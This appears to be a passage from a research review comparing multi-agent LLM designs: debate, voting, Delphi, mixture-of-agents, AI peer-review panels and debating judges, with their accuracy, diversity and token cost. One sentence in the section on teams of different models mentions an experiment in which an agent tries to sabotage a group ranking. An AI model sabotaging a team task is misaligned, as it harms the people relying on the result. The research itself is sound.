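Instructions to preserve differences had a much clearer effect. Under full Delphi, agreement hardly changed during the exchange, and the number of distinct claims rose slightly. The instructions increased the average number of distinct claims in all four structured methods, and each method showed an increase on all 40 news items.

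Brainwriting kept the most claims in both forms, and its agents became less alike as the exchange went on. A claim can survive along a chain without the whole group adopting it. In the bare form, 28% of the new claims that Jiang and colleagues traced lasted at least three steps, compared with 14% in free discussion. This suggests that the seedlings in the mechanic's story would be more likely to survive in a chain than in a meeting.

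More claims do not by themselves make a better discussion, because about nine in ten claims went beyond the news report, and a higher count mostly means more speculation about causes and consequences. The instructions to preserve differences also led agents to drop more of the original facts. At the fourth stage, agents retained 55% of the report under full Delphi and 71% under bare Delphi. Under bare brainwriting, they retained 74%, and their range of claims still grew. Jiang and colleagues did not have anyone rate the quality of the texts.

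### One agent writing a list

These experiments start from the idea that agents are most varied before they read one another's work. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (Cui, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the opposite is true.

The experiment used 300 open questions, such as what would happen if nobody could lie, or what other uses a brick has. For each question, a model first listed 2, 4, 8 or 16 perspectives, such as ethical, psychological and political. Agents then wrote one short answer per perspective in three setups, with the same perspectives and prompts in each. In the first, a single agent wrote all the answers in one reply. In the second, a separate agent wrote each answer without seeing the others. In the third, agents wrote one after another, and each read the earlier answers before writing its own.

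This test is fairer than most because every setup gets the same perspectives. Many studies compare a group of agents that have different roles with a single agent that has none, so any extra variety may come from the roles.

Each setup then ran the task again for three more rounds, with all earlier answers in the prompt and an instruction not to repeat them. The table gives Vendi scores for sets of eight answers, so the maximum is 8.

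| Setup | GPT-4.1-mini, first to fourth round | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, first to fourth round | Qwen3-32B, first to fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes all eight | 4.34 to 4.71 | 4.08 to 4.52 | 4.72 to 5.15 |
| Eight agents in sequence | 3.34 to 3.67 | 3.69 to 3.81 | 4.22 to 4.21 |
| Eight isolated agents | 3.03 to 3.63 | 2.92 to 3.49 | 3.68 to 4.18 |

Isolated agents' answers overlapped the most, because the agents could not see when another had already given the same answer, and copies of one model tend to think of the same things. They improved mostly in the second round, when they could read earlier answers and were told to avoid them. Designs between the extremes fit this explanation. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote eight answers in the first round, it scored 4.09 with two agents writing four each and 3.70 with four agents writing two each.

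Seeing earlier answers can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that answered in sequence saw them too and still did worse than the single agent. Cui and colleagues suggest that a model writing a list follows the human habit of making each item add something new, but they did not test this.

The title overstates what the experiment can show. The agents in these groups didn't criticise one another or revise a draft, so the result isn't about debate or peer review. Each answer was also a single sentence, and a model that can list eight different uses for a brick may not be able to write eight different stories in one reply. GPT-4o flagged only 74 of about 210,000 answers for logical errors, and 81% of the flagged answers came from isolated agents, but it checked only for contradictions and not for dull or useless ideas.

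The contrast with debate is still informative because in both cases agents read what others had written. Nguyen and colleagues had agents combine the best elements of their peers' answers, and the outputs became more alike. When Cui and colleagues had agents avoid what was already written, the answers became more varied. In the news experiment, instructions to preserve differences also stopped Delphi groups from converging. Exchange seems to narrow the range of ideas mainly when agents are told to agree or synthesize, or are not told to preserve differences.

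For the mechanic's story, a user could apply this by asking one agent to list eight different things the compartment might contain, then giving each writer a different item before any feedback begins. That should keep two writers in the same group from both writing about a stowaway. It may not make the stories differ between runs, because Cui and colleagues measured variety only within one set of answers, and the model could write much the same list every time. A user who needs different stories from repeated runs could include the earlier lists in the prompt and tell the agent to avoid everything on them.

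## Results on reviews, advice and forecasts

A research paper sent to a conference usually has human reviews and a decision, a pupil's essay may have a teacher's mark, and a forecast eventually comes true or doesn't. Researchers can use these records to check whether discussion brings agents closer to something outside the group, as well as closer to one another. They can't do this with story endings, which have no right answer to look up.

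### Eight reviewers with similar blind spots

For *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. At such conferences, several reviewers score a paper separately, the authors reply in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior reviewer called the area chair decides. Wei and colleagues compared the models with recorded human judgements from all four stages.

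Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as another human's would, and Kimi K3 did best. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

Batra and colleagues' formula for effective voters, which they used for three agents, becomes 8 / (1 + 7ρ) for eight. If each model is as accurate as one person and people's errors are independent, 2.4 to 3.0 effective reviewers corresponds to a correlation ρ of 0.33 to 0.24. As a panel grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a hundred models would be equivalent to only three or four people. This is a rough estimate because human errors aren't fully independent, but a ninth model would add little.

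Even combined, the eight reviews missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. The panel may be better than this figure suggests because, as Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out, the measure doesn't count problems that only the models raised.

When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Newsroom America also describes a test in which nine models made the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when given the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews, though, because the conference had read those reviews before deciding. Equally good reviews by other people would probably have produced some extra disagreement too.

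Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. So mixing model families is not enough to make reviewers independent. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also reports excessive agreement among AI reviewers at another conference, both on the same paper and across papers.

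*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that two human reviewers who read the same AI report may repeat each other's mistakes, and that it can be better to give the report to only one of them. Similarly, a user with several reviewing agents could have one of them read only the paper under review.

### Which feedback authors preferred

A review can match human scores and still be of little use for revising the paper. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) measures usefulness by having authors rank three AI reports on their own paper by how much they would help improve it. The study covers 44 meta-analyses in economics, which are papers that combine the results of earlier studies.

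A leading model wrote one report in a single pass. The other two came from multi-agent debate tools called mad-research and paper-workshop, which Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. They registered their plan in advance, hid which system had written each report, and held all three to the same length and template.

The authors preferred the single pass to both debate tools. On average, they ranked it 0.66 places better than mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places better than paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95), which used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass. If every author gave a full ranking without ties, the average ranks were about 1.6 for the single pass and 2.2 for each debate tool.

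This is some of the best evidence on debate in open-ended work, because the readers knew the papers thoroughly and couldn't tell which method they were rating. It doesn't cover every use of a review, because the papers were finished, and an author may have little use for a report that finds a deep problem at that stage. Keeping the reviews to the same length may also have removed an advantage of debate, if the debating agents found more problems than would fit.

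An LLM judge, Gemini, reached the opposite conclusion and ranked paper-workshop first, though its model family had written none of the reports. LLM judges and authors also disagreed about human reviews. Authors who remembered their journal's referee report usually ranked it first and never last, while three AI judges almost always ranked it last. Authors knew which report was the real one in that comparison, and may have felt some loyalty to a report that had helped them get published. But that loyalty can't explain the disagreement over the AI reports. This disagreement weakens the case for the group designs that Ma and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested on proposals and technical documents, since most of the evidence for those designs came from LLM judges.

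### Judges that debate a score

Judges can also debate one another. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a single judge with pairs of judges on 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles. Human raters had scored every text from 1 to 5 on qualities such as organisation and fluency.

In the main debate, a strict judge and a lenient judge first scored a text separately. Then, in each of four rounds, they read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores. The software averaged their last scores. Song and colleagues also ran one debate in which both judges had the same neutral instructions, and another that kept the strict and lenient roles but hid every number, so each judge read only the other's reasons.

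The table gives averages over six models, including GPT-4o-mini and several open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the human score, so large misses count most.

| Method | Essays: average score | Essays: error | Summaries: average score | Summaries: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
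| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.94 | 0.68 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.58 | 4.23 | 0.50 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.88 |
| Debate, equal roles | 3.25 | 0.73 | 3.96 | 0.69 |
| Debate, strict and lenient | 2.90 | 0.94 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| Debate, strict and lenient, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 3.67 | 0.99 |

Debate between unequal roles lowered scores. It also made the ranking of the texts agree less with the human ranking, which adding a constant to every score would not fix. The correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.50 to 0.42 for essays and from 0.46 to 0.41 for summaries. The lenient judge had the smallest error, probably because the human raters were generous, but it ranked texts slightly worse than the neutral judge.

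The strict judge influenced the final scores more than the lenient judge did. Averaging the two judges' separate scores would have given 3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries, and the debates ended 0.25 and 0.12 points lower. The instructions may explain part of this. In the essay task, Song and colleagues told the strict judge that it *may* raise a score it had set too harshly, but ordered the lenient judge to lower any high score it had given without evidence. In the summary task, the two judges had equivalent instructions in opposite directions, and the gap was about half as large.

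Qian found that a hostile tone changed what agents said far more than what they chose. Here the role changed the judgement itself, perhaps because a 3 out of 5 has no fixed meaning, so an instruction to be strict partly redefines the scale.

Hiding the scores raised the error on both tasks and widened the gap between the two judges' final scores from 0.18 to 0.39 on essays and from 0.08 to 0.22 on summaries. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges use scores to calibrate against each other. That seems right, because a lenient judge that reads only a list of faults can't tell whether the strict judge still rated the essay as average.

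Showing judges less of each other's output therefore doesn't always help. But Song and colleagues hid scores only in debates with unequal roles, so it's unclear how hiding them would affect two neutral judges. The single judge, which saw no other judge's output, did better than either version of the debate between strict and lenient judges. The harm came from showing judges each other's reasons without the scores those reasons supported.

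The averages also hide large differences between models. Debate between a strict and a lenient judge raised GPT-4o-mini's error on essays from 0.52 to 1.21, while Gemma 3 27B's error stayed at 0.53. Debate with equal roles did better than a single judge for Qwen3.5-27B on both tasks, but it raised Gemma 3 12B's error on essays from 0.64 to 1.04. The two Qwen3.5-9B judges began a full point apart on essays. After one exchange they were 0.09 apart, but well below the human score. When the two roles were given to different models, no pair beat the best single judge.

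### What agreement with people can establish

If a school wants marks like those its own teachers would give, it should measure agreement with those teachers. Agreement with people is much weaker evidence that a judgement is correct, and it depends on which people the researcher asks.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows this with the collection of summaries that Song and colleagues drew on. Two panels, one of experts and one of crowdworkers, had rated the same 1,600 summaries under the same instructions. A Qwen judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average rating from three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the average rating from five crowdworkers.

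Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did, so the model wasn't the problem either. The experts' ratings varied with the program that wrote the summary, while the crowdworkers' varied mainly with the news article. The two panels were apparently judging different things, and Narayanan doesn't claim to know which panel was right.

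The experts also saw one another's scores between their two rounds of rating, and their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rise could reflect correction or conformity, as it could among agents. An experiment that uses such ratings as its standard compares agents that have seen their peers' scores with experts who have seen theirs.

Another difficulty is that averaging human ratings hides disagreement. If one reviewer gives a paper 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, a judge that answers 3 agrees perfectly with the average, though neither reviewer holds that view. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that comparing LLM judges with pooled ratings often makes them seem to match or beat people on the items where people disagree.

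This may partly explain the result in *Style over Substance* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer than a human reviewer to the average human score on 504 conference papers (0.882 against 0.835, out of 1). A reviewer that always gave a middling score could also do well on that measure. The model's scores were still informative, since an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one about 71% of the time. But the paper warns that such agreement doesn't rule out systematic bias about language.

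Language models may have helped write some of the reviews that are counted as human. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in a survey at the ICML 2026 conference, 22.5% of reviewers assigned to a rule against any use of language models said they had used one anyway. If this is common elsewhere, some of the agreement between models and people is agreement with reviews that models helped produce.

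The models may also be better reviewers than people. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. A model that noticed what people overlook would agree with them less as it improved.

Researchers can plant errors in an article so that they know what a good reviewer should find. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) planted flaws in 200 articles from leading journals. Four models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of them. On the unaltered articles, 75.6% of the models' reviews recommended major revision or rejection, so a harsh recommendation was a poor sign of a careful review. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but they would be a useful test of whether reviewers find more errors after discussion or only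 agree more about them.

Human approval of what a group of models found doesn't show what the group missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The 60% acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the other 800 papers are good.

The overlap between reviewers helps estimate how many good papers the panel missed. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 passed over, 30 were nominated only by reviewer 1, 30 only by reviewer 2, and 6 by both. If reviewers 1 and 2 choose independently, all three should have missed 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 good papers. If they tend to overlook the same papers, the number is higher. The panel therefore found at most 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers do share blind spots, so a real panel could well find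 a smaller share of good papers than this kind of estimate gives.

### Advice from a structured discussion

Advice on a decision can rarely be compared even with a human score. In *From Debate to Deliberation*, Prakash (2026) tested whether a stricter procedure would help groups of models with 45 tasks, such as analysing a policy or choosing a software architecture.

The four agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One defined the problem, one looked for new options, one challenged assumptions, and one combined ideas. Each first submitted its view privately. In the discussion, agents had to label each contribution as one of 14 moves, such as "propose", "challenge" or "bridge", and a shared workspace listed open disagreements. The group then had to deliver a decision, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the question.

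On the 40 tasks that weren't routine, this procedure scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.54). But a single agent scored 0.60 points higher than the procedure on overall quality (0.15 to 1.06) and used about 1/62 as many tokens, so the procedure wasn't worthwhile on the average task. Unstructured debate presumably trailed the single agent by even more.

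The exception was tasks that required combining partial perspectives, where the structured group scored 9.56 and beat every alternative. On routine decisions it scored only 5.39. This pattern fits Qian's suggestion that agents should have different information instead of different attitudes.

A minority report could also be valuable in itself, because someone who asks a group for advice may want to know that one agent expected the plan to fail, and a vote or a synthesis can easily hide that disagreement. The groups produced such a report in 98% of cases, but the procedure requires one, so that rate is little evidence that the dissent was serious. Prakash also couldn't separate the effects of the roles, labels and phases, so a user can't tell which parts are safe to leave out.

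### Forecasts, speaking order and consensus

Forecasts provide the clearest test of a group because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three small or medium-sized open models discuss 20 economic events and make numerical forecasts connected with US inflation. Each debate had two rounds, and each arrangement ran five times per event.

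The arrangements differed in who could read what, and when:

- In *within-round* debate, agents spoke in turn and read only what earlier speakers had written in the same round.
- In *cross-round* debate, agents wrote the second round after reading the whole first round, but didn't see one another's new answers.
- *Rank-adaptive* debate worked like cross-round debate, except that a judge model ranked the agents after the first round. Higher-ranked agents tended to speak earlier in the second round, and the lowest-ranked one had to stay silent.
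- With *no interaction*, each agent worked alone.

Zargari Marandi measured interaction as the share of turns in which an agent named a peer and used a word such as "agree" or "challenge". Convergence was the fraction by which the variance of the forecasts fell from the first round to the last, with any increase counted as zero.

Agents interacted most in within-round debate, where the share of turns that referred to a peer was 6.4 percentage points higher than in rank-adaptive debate. They converged most in rank-adaptive debate, where convergence was 0.21 higher than in within-round debate and 0.29 higher than in cross-round debate. Agents used less varied words in their arguments in all three kinds of debate than they did without interaction. Within-round and cross-round debate didn't differ significantly on any measure, so speaking order alone had no clear effect.

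The extra convergence in rank-adaptive debate may have little to do with persuasion. A silenced agent presumably gives no forecast in the last round, so some of the extra convergence could come from dropping its forecast. Suppose three agents forecast 1, 2 and 6%, which gives a variance of 4.67. If the judge silences the agent that forecast 6% and the others repeat their forecasts, the variance falls to 0.25 and convergence is 0.95, although no agent has changed its forecast. The two debates that silenced no agents did not converge significantly more than agents working alone.

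None of these measures shows whether the forecasts improved. Suppose three agents put the chance of an event at 20, 60 and 70%, and after a debate all of them say 50%. They now agree, but their average forecast was already 50%, so the debate did not change its accuracy. To find out whether the debate helped, a researcher would have to save the forecasts from before and after it and score both sets once the outcome is known.

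## What a group costs, and when one model or a vote does as well

Comparing the forecasts saved before and after a debate shows whether the debate improved them, but not whether it was worth the extra computation. With the same computation, a user could have collected more separate forecasts or had one agent revise its own forecast several times.

### Converting a debate into separate attempts

Developers usually measure computation in tokens, counting both those a model reads and those it writes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of separate attempts that use as many tokens as one debate:

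k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of versions each agent writes (including the first), and r is the share of a single attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. KT is the total number of versions, and the other term accounts for agents reading their peers' versions.

If the prompt for the mechanic's story takes 100 tokens and the story takes 400, r is 0.8. When three agents each write a draft and revise it once, k = 6 + 6 × 0.8 = 10.8. The formula leaves out each agent's rereading of its own draft, which adds 2.4. The debate therefore produces six versions using about as many tokens as 13 separate drafts. The difference in price is smaller, because providers usually charge less for reading than for writing.

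Because budgets rarely match exactly, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that a researcher who claims a group helps must show that it beats an alternative that used at least as much computation. Under the same rule, a researcher who claims it doesn't help need only show that an alternative did as well with no more computation. A vote on the agents' first answers never uses more computation than the debate, because the debate has to produce those answers anyway.

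### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with this vote and proposed a theory to explain the result. In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, which is also how often the agent gives that answer on average. The agent then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

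If three agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, each has a belief of 3/5, or 60%, in the right answer. After one round, each agent's weights add up to 8.

| Right answers among the three | How often this happens | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75.0% |

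Averaged over the four cases, the new belief is again exactly 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in every round, provided that each agent has the same average belief as the agents whose answers it reads. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. Individual debates move towards or away from the right answer, but these movements cancel out on average.

Voting does help in this example. A majority vote on the first answers is right in 43.2 + 21.6 = 64.8% of cases. A vote on the answers the agents give after the round is right in 64.2%. The second vote is slightly worse because all three agents now hold the same belief, which makes them more likely to be wrong together. Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes almost certain to succeed as the number of agents grows, even if each agent is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is the most likely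 one. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding agents makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

In one set of experiments, five copies of a model answered seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, two rounds of debate 73.8% and a vote on the first answers 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the single agent averaged 62.0%, two rounds of debate 69.3% and the vote 72.4%. With both models, debate was less accurate on average after five rounds than after two.

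With Qwen, the vote's lead over debate came entirely from the arithmetic set, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Over the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points without arithmetic. The safer conclusion is that the vote did as well as debate with much less computation, rather than that it was generally more accurate.

### When the theorem doesn't apply

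The model includes only the agents' answers, not their arguments. If agents can recognise a better argument, a right answer should add more weight than a wrong one. In the example, if each right answer adds 2 and each wrong answer adds 1, average belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 66% in one round. If the arguments for wrong answers are more persuasive, average belief in the right answer falls.

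Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Accuracy would also stay flat if good arguments corrected as many answers as bad arguments made wrong, so the result doesn't show that the agents merely counted answers.

They also used the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was right, so no agent could lose a right answer. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9%, well above the vote. No user has the key, so they tried using the majority's answer instead. In one version, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in the other, agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average after two rounds to about 76%, still slightly below a vote held before any debate.

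The theorem also assumes a list of possible answers, each either right or wrong. The mechanic's story has no such list, and a revision can make it a little better without changing its central idea. A critic's comment might help make the ending less abrupt, which a vote can't do. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, debate scored higher on creative tasks than a judge's choice among first drafts, but it cost more.

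Choi and colleagues ran only one test on free text, a small one on summarizing news articles. They scored the best agent's summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary. The score was 0.276 without debate and between 0.269 and 0.283 after one to three rounds. This measure would miss many improvements in clarity or judgement, so the result is weak evidence about whether debate helps with open-ended work.

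### Debate against revising alone

A vote on first answers doesn't show what agents could achieve by checking their own work. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of a small open model. Each agent answered and then revised twice before the team voted. In the debate, agents read the answers and shortened reasoning of their nine peers. In self-revision, they received the same instructions but no peer text. A control group read coherent reasoning about unrelated problems, which shows the effect of extra, irrelevant text.

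The mathematics problems used unusually large numbers, and the academic questions covered subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Questions and model | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-revision | Tokens per problem, debate | Tokens per problem, self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
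| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Academic, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Academic, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Academic, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate was less accurate than self-revision in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-revision, mostly for reading. In Qwen's mathematics debates, agents read 15,812 tokens per problem and wrote 2,428.

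Ministral's very low score in mathematics deserves little weight because a limit of 350 tokens per answer cut off many of its longer replies before it had stated a result. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit for the academic questions, and the gap between debate and self-revision on those questions was only 3.3 points.

Qwen agents adopted their peers' most common answer in 85.5% of cases on the academic questions, the highest rate. But Qwen agents that revised alone also ended up with their team's most common answer 81.7% of the time, so many of the agents counted in the 85.5% would probably have given that answer anyway.

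Showing agents fewer peers lowered the adoption rate only modestly. With Qwen, it was 77.2% on academic questions when agents saw two peers and 85.5% when they saw nine. In mathematics, the rates were 69.4% and 73.4%. Debate was never more accurate than self-revision, whether agents saw two, four or nine peers. These results weaken the case for simply limiting the number of peers, though they don't cover rules such as showing an agent the most different answers.

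Qwen's results also show that a debate can fail to help even when it corrects mistakes at a higher rate than it causes them. On the academic questions, agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and changed 12.9% of their right answers to wrong ones. If these rates stay constant, a formula in *PACE* shows that gains and losses balance at an accuracy of 18.9 / (18.9 + 12.9) = 59.4%. Agents that start above this level get worse on average. The Qwen agents' actual average accuracy after the last round was 59.9%.

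However, voting on first answers looks weak in this experiment. In mathematics, the ten first answers from Qwen included the right one for only 39.7% of problems, so no vote on them could have scored higher. Self-revision reached 61.0%. The prompt had limited first answers to four lines, and agents seem to have needed more room. With enough room, one agent may be sufficient. On the academic questions, a single Qwen agent with ten times the usual space was 6 points more accurate than the debating team.

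### Comparisons at equal budgets

Other researchers have given groups and single models roughly the same budget, with mixed results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 group set-ups from nine studies. Groups beat a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these groups lost their advantage when compared with several separate attempts. Against several attempts or a matched budget, groups were 4.2 points less accurate on average. Six of the nine studies were designed to challenge the value of groups, so the average doesn't represent the whole field.

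*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 23 small models. Debate among three agents beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three sets of questions but had no clear advantage over a vote among nine separate answers. Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out. A user who could predict which questions would benefit from debate could save most of the computation, but the early signals in that study only identified questions on which debate was unlikely to do harm.

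*Think More or Read More?* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. If each agent has a fixed number of tokens, reading a peer's text leaves fewer for its own reasoning. Separate attempts with a vote then do at least as well as debate, unless the peers' text lets an agent solve problems it couldn't have solved with more reasoning.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest results in favour of groups. It compares several methods on 1,000 academic questions, using Llama 3.1 70B and up to about 20 times the estimated computing time of one answer. The best accuracy was 64.3% for a single answer, 68.7% for a vote among separate answers, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for *mixture-of-agents*. In mixture-of-agents, several agents write answers, and other agents read all of them and write improved ones. After one or more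 of these layers, a final model combines the answers into one.

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so debate's lead over voting could be due to chance. Wunderlich and colleagues also tried many settings for each method and reported the best, which favours methods with more settings to vary. They recommend voting when the budget is at most three times that of a single answer. Self-revision did worse than a single answer here, unlike in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment. Whether it helps evidently depends on the model and the prompts, so a user can't assume that it is a strong or a weak alternative.

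Spending the money on a better model raised accuracy more than any of these methods. No group of copies of Llama 3.1 8B reached 53%, while a single answer from the 70B model scored 64.3%. Using the 70B model to combine the 8B model's answers didn't make up for weak drafts. Accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 69.6% when the 8B model combined the 70B model's answers.

### Does it help to mix models?

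Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. They used groups of different models, expecting each to contribute its own strengths. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* by replacing the six different models with six answers from the best of them, a version they called Self-MoA.

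The test used real users' instructions, many of them open-ended, and a GPT-4 judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The best model alone won 53.1% of comparisons, the mixed group 59.1% and Self-MoA 65.7%. Combining several answers helped, but taking them from different models did not. Across more than 70 combinations tested on each of three question sets, better answers and more varied answers both improved the result, but quality mattered more.

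Mixing models can still help when they are about equally good. When 30 answers from one model had already been combined, adding a second model of similar strength raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5 points. *WISE* (2025) reports that a debate among different models beat repeated separate answers and self-revision at a similar cost on the SMART-840 puzzle set.

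In Self-MoA, the agents never talk to one another. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four different models that discussed questions freely for four rounds and then voted. The table gives results on 100 questions from each of five tests.

| Questions | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
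| Broad academic | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| Short factual | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Very hard expert | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their expert by 6.3 to 41.1%. These percentages compare the team with the last column, which shows the score if someone could always pick out the member with the right answer. Teams scored within 2 points of the best single model on four of the five tests. They beat the vote on all five, though only the difference on the very hard questions is clearly too large to be chance. Discussion can therefore be worthwhile when members differ in ability and the user doesn't know which is best. A user who knows the best model can use it alone and save the cost of the other three.

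In another experiment, one agent received expert advice on ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. The other agents often proposed a compromise instead of deferring to this expert. When the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, another agent suggested moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more made larger errors, and so did larger teams. Compromising also limited the damage when one agent tried to sabotage the ranking.

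The first test of Qian's suggestion to give agents different information was discouraging. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a choice among four candidates between five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, so that they could find the right candidate only by pooling it. Debate succeeded in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote among separate answers at nearly the same cost. Both did worse than guessing (25%) and far worse than one agent with all the evidence (92.5%). The agents rarely shared all the evidence they had been given. Stronger models may do better, but if all the information fits into one prompt, it makes sense to put it there.

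### A minimal test before adopting a group

Very little of this evidence comes from open-ended work or current leading models, so anyone who plans to run a group regularly should test it on their own task. The test should have four arms, all using the same model and general instructions. If the group's critics get a checklist, the agent that revises alone should get it too.

The budget below assumes the same 100-token prompt and 400-token stories. It includes the stories the judge reads but not the short instructions for judging and revision.

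| Arm | Procedure | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Three drafts, one round of debate, a judge chooses one of the three final stories | 7,800 |
| First drafts | The same judge chooses one of the group's three first drafts | 2,700 |
| Separate drafts | Nine new drafts, the same judge chooses one | 8,100 |
| Self-revision | One draft, revised nine times by its author | 8,600 |

Counting the judge's reading lowers the number of separate drafts from 13 to nine. Other designs need their own calculation. Blind peer review, for example, costs about nine times as much as one draft by its designers' estimate. It is best to measure the cost by running the group on a few prompts. Nine revisions may also be too many, so the user can try different numbers on practice prompts and keep the one that works best, even if it costs less than the group.

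The comparison with first drafts should come first because it requires no new stories. Readers see the group's final story and the first draft the judge chose, unlabeled and in random order. If they don't prefer the final story more than half the time, the exchange probably isn't worth paying for, and the user can skip the remaining comparisons.

If the group passes, readers compare its stories with those from separate drafts and from self-revision. The readers should be people who would use the texts, since in Havranek and Irsova's study LLM judges and authors disagreed about which reviews were useful. Fifty prompts are a reasonable minimum. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win 33 or more of the 50 comparisons only about 3% of the time. If readers prefer the group's stories 70% of the time, the group would reach 33 wins in roughly four tests out of five. Detecting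 a 60% preference as reliably takes about 200 prompts, and a user may decide that such a small advantage isn't worth the trouble.

The user should adopt the group only if it beats both self-revision and separate drafts with a judge. If it beats only self-revision, separate drafts and a judge are enough. Someone who needs several different stories from one prompt should also run each method five times on some of the prompts and compare the Vendi scores, which measure how varied the stories are.
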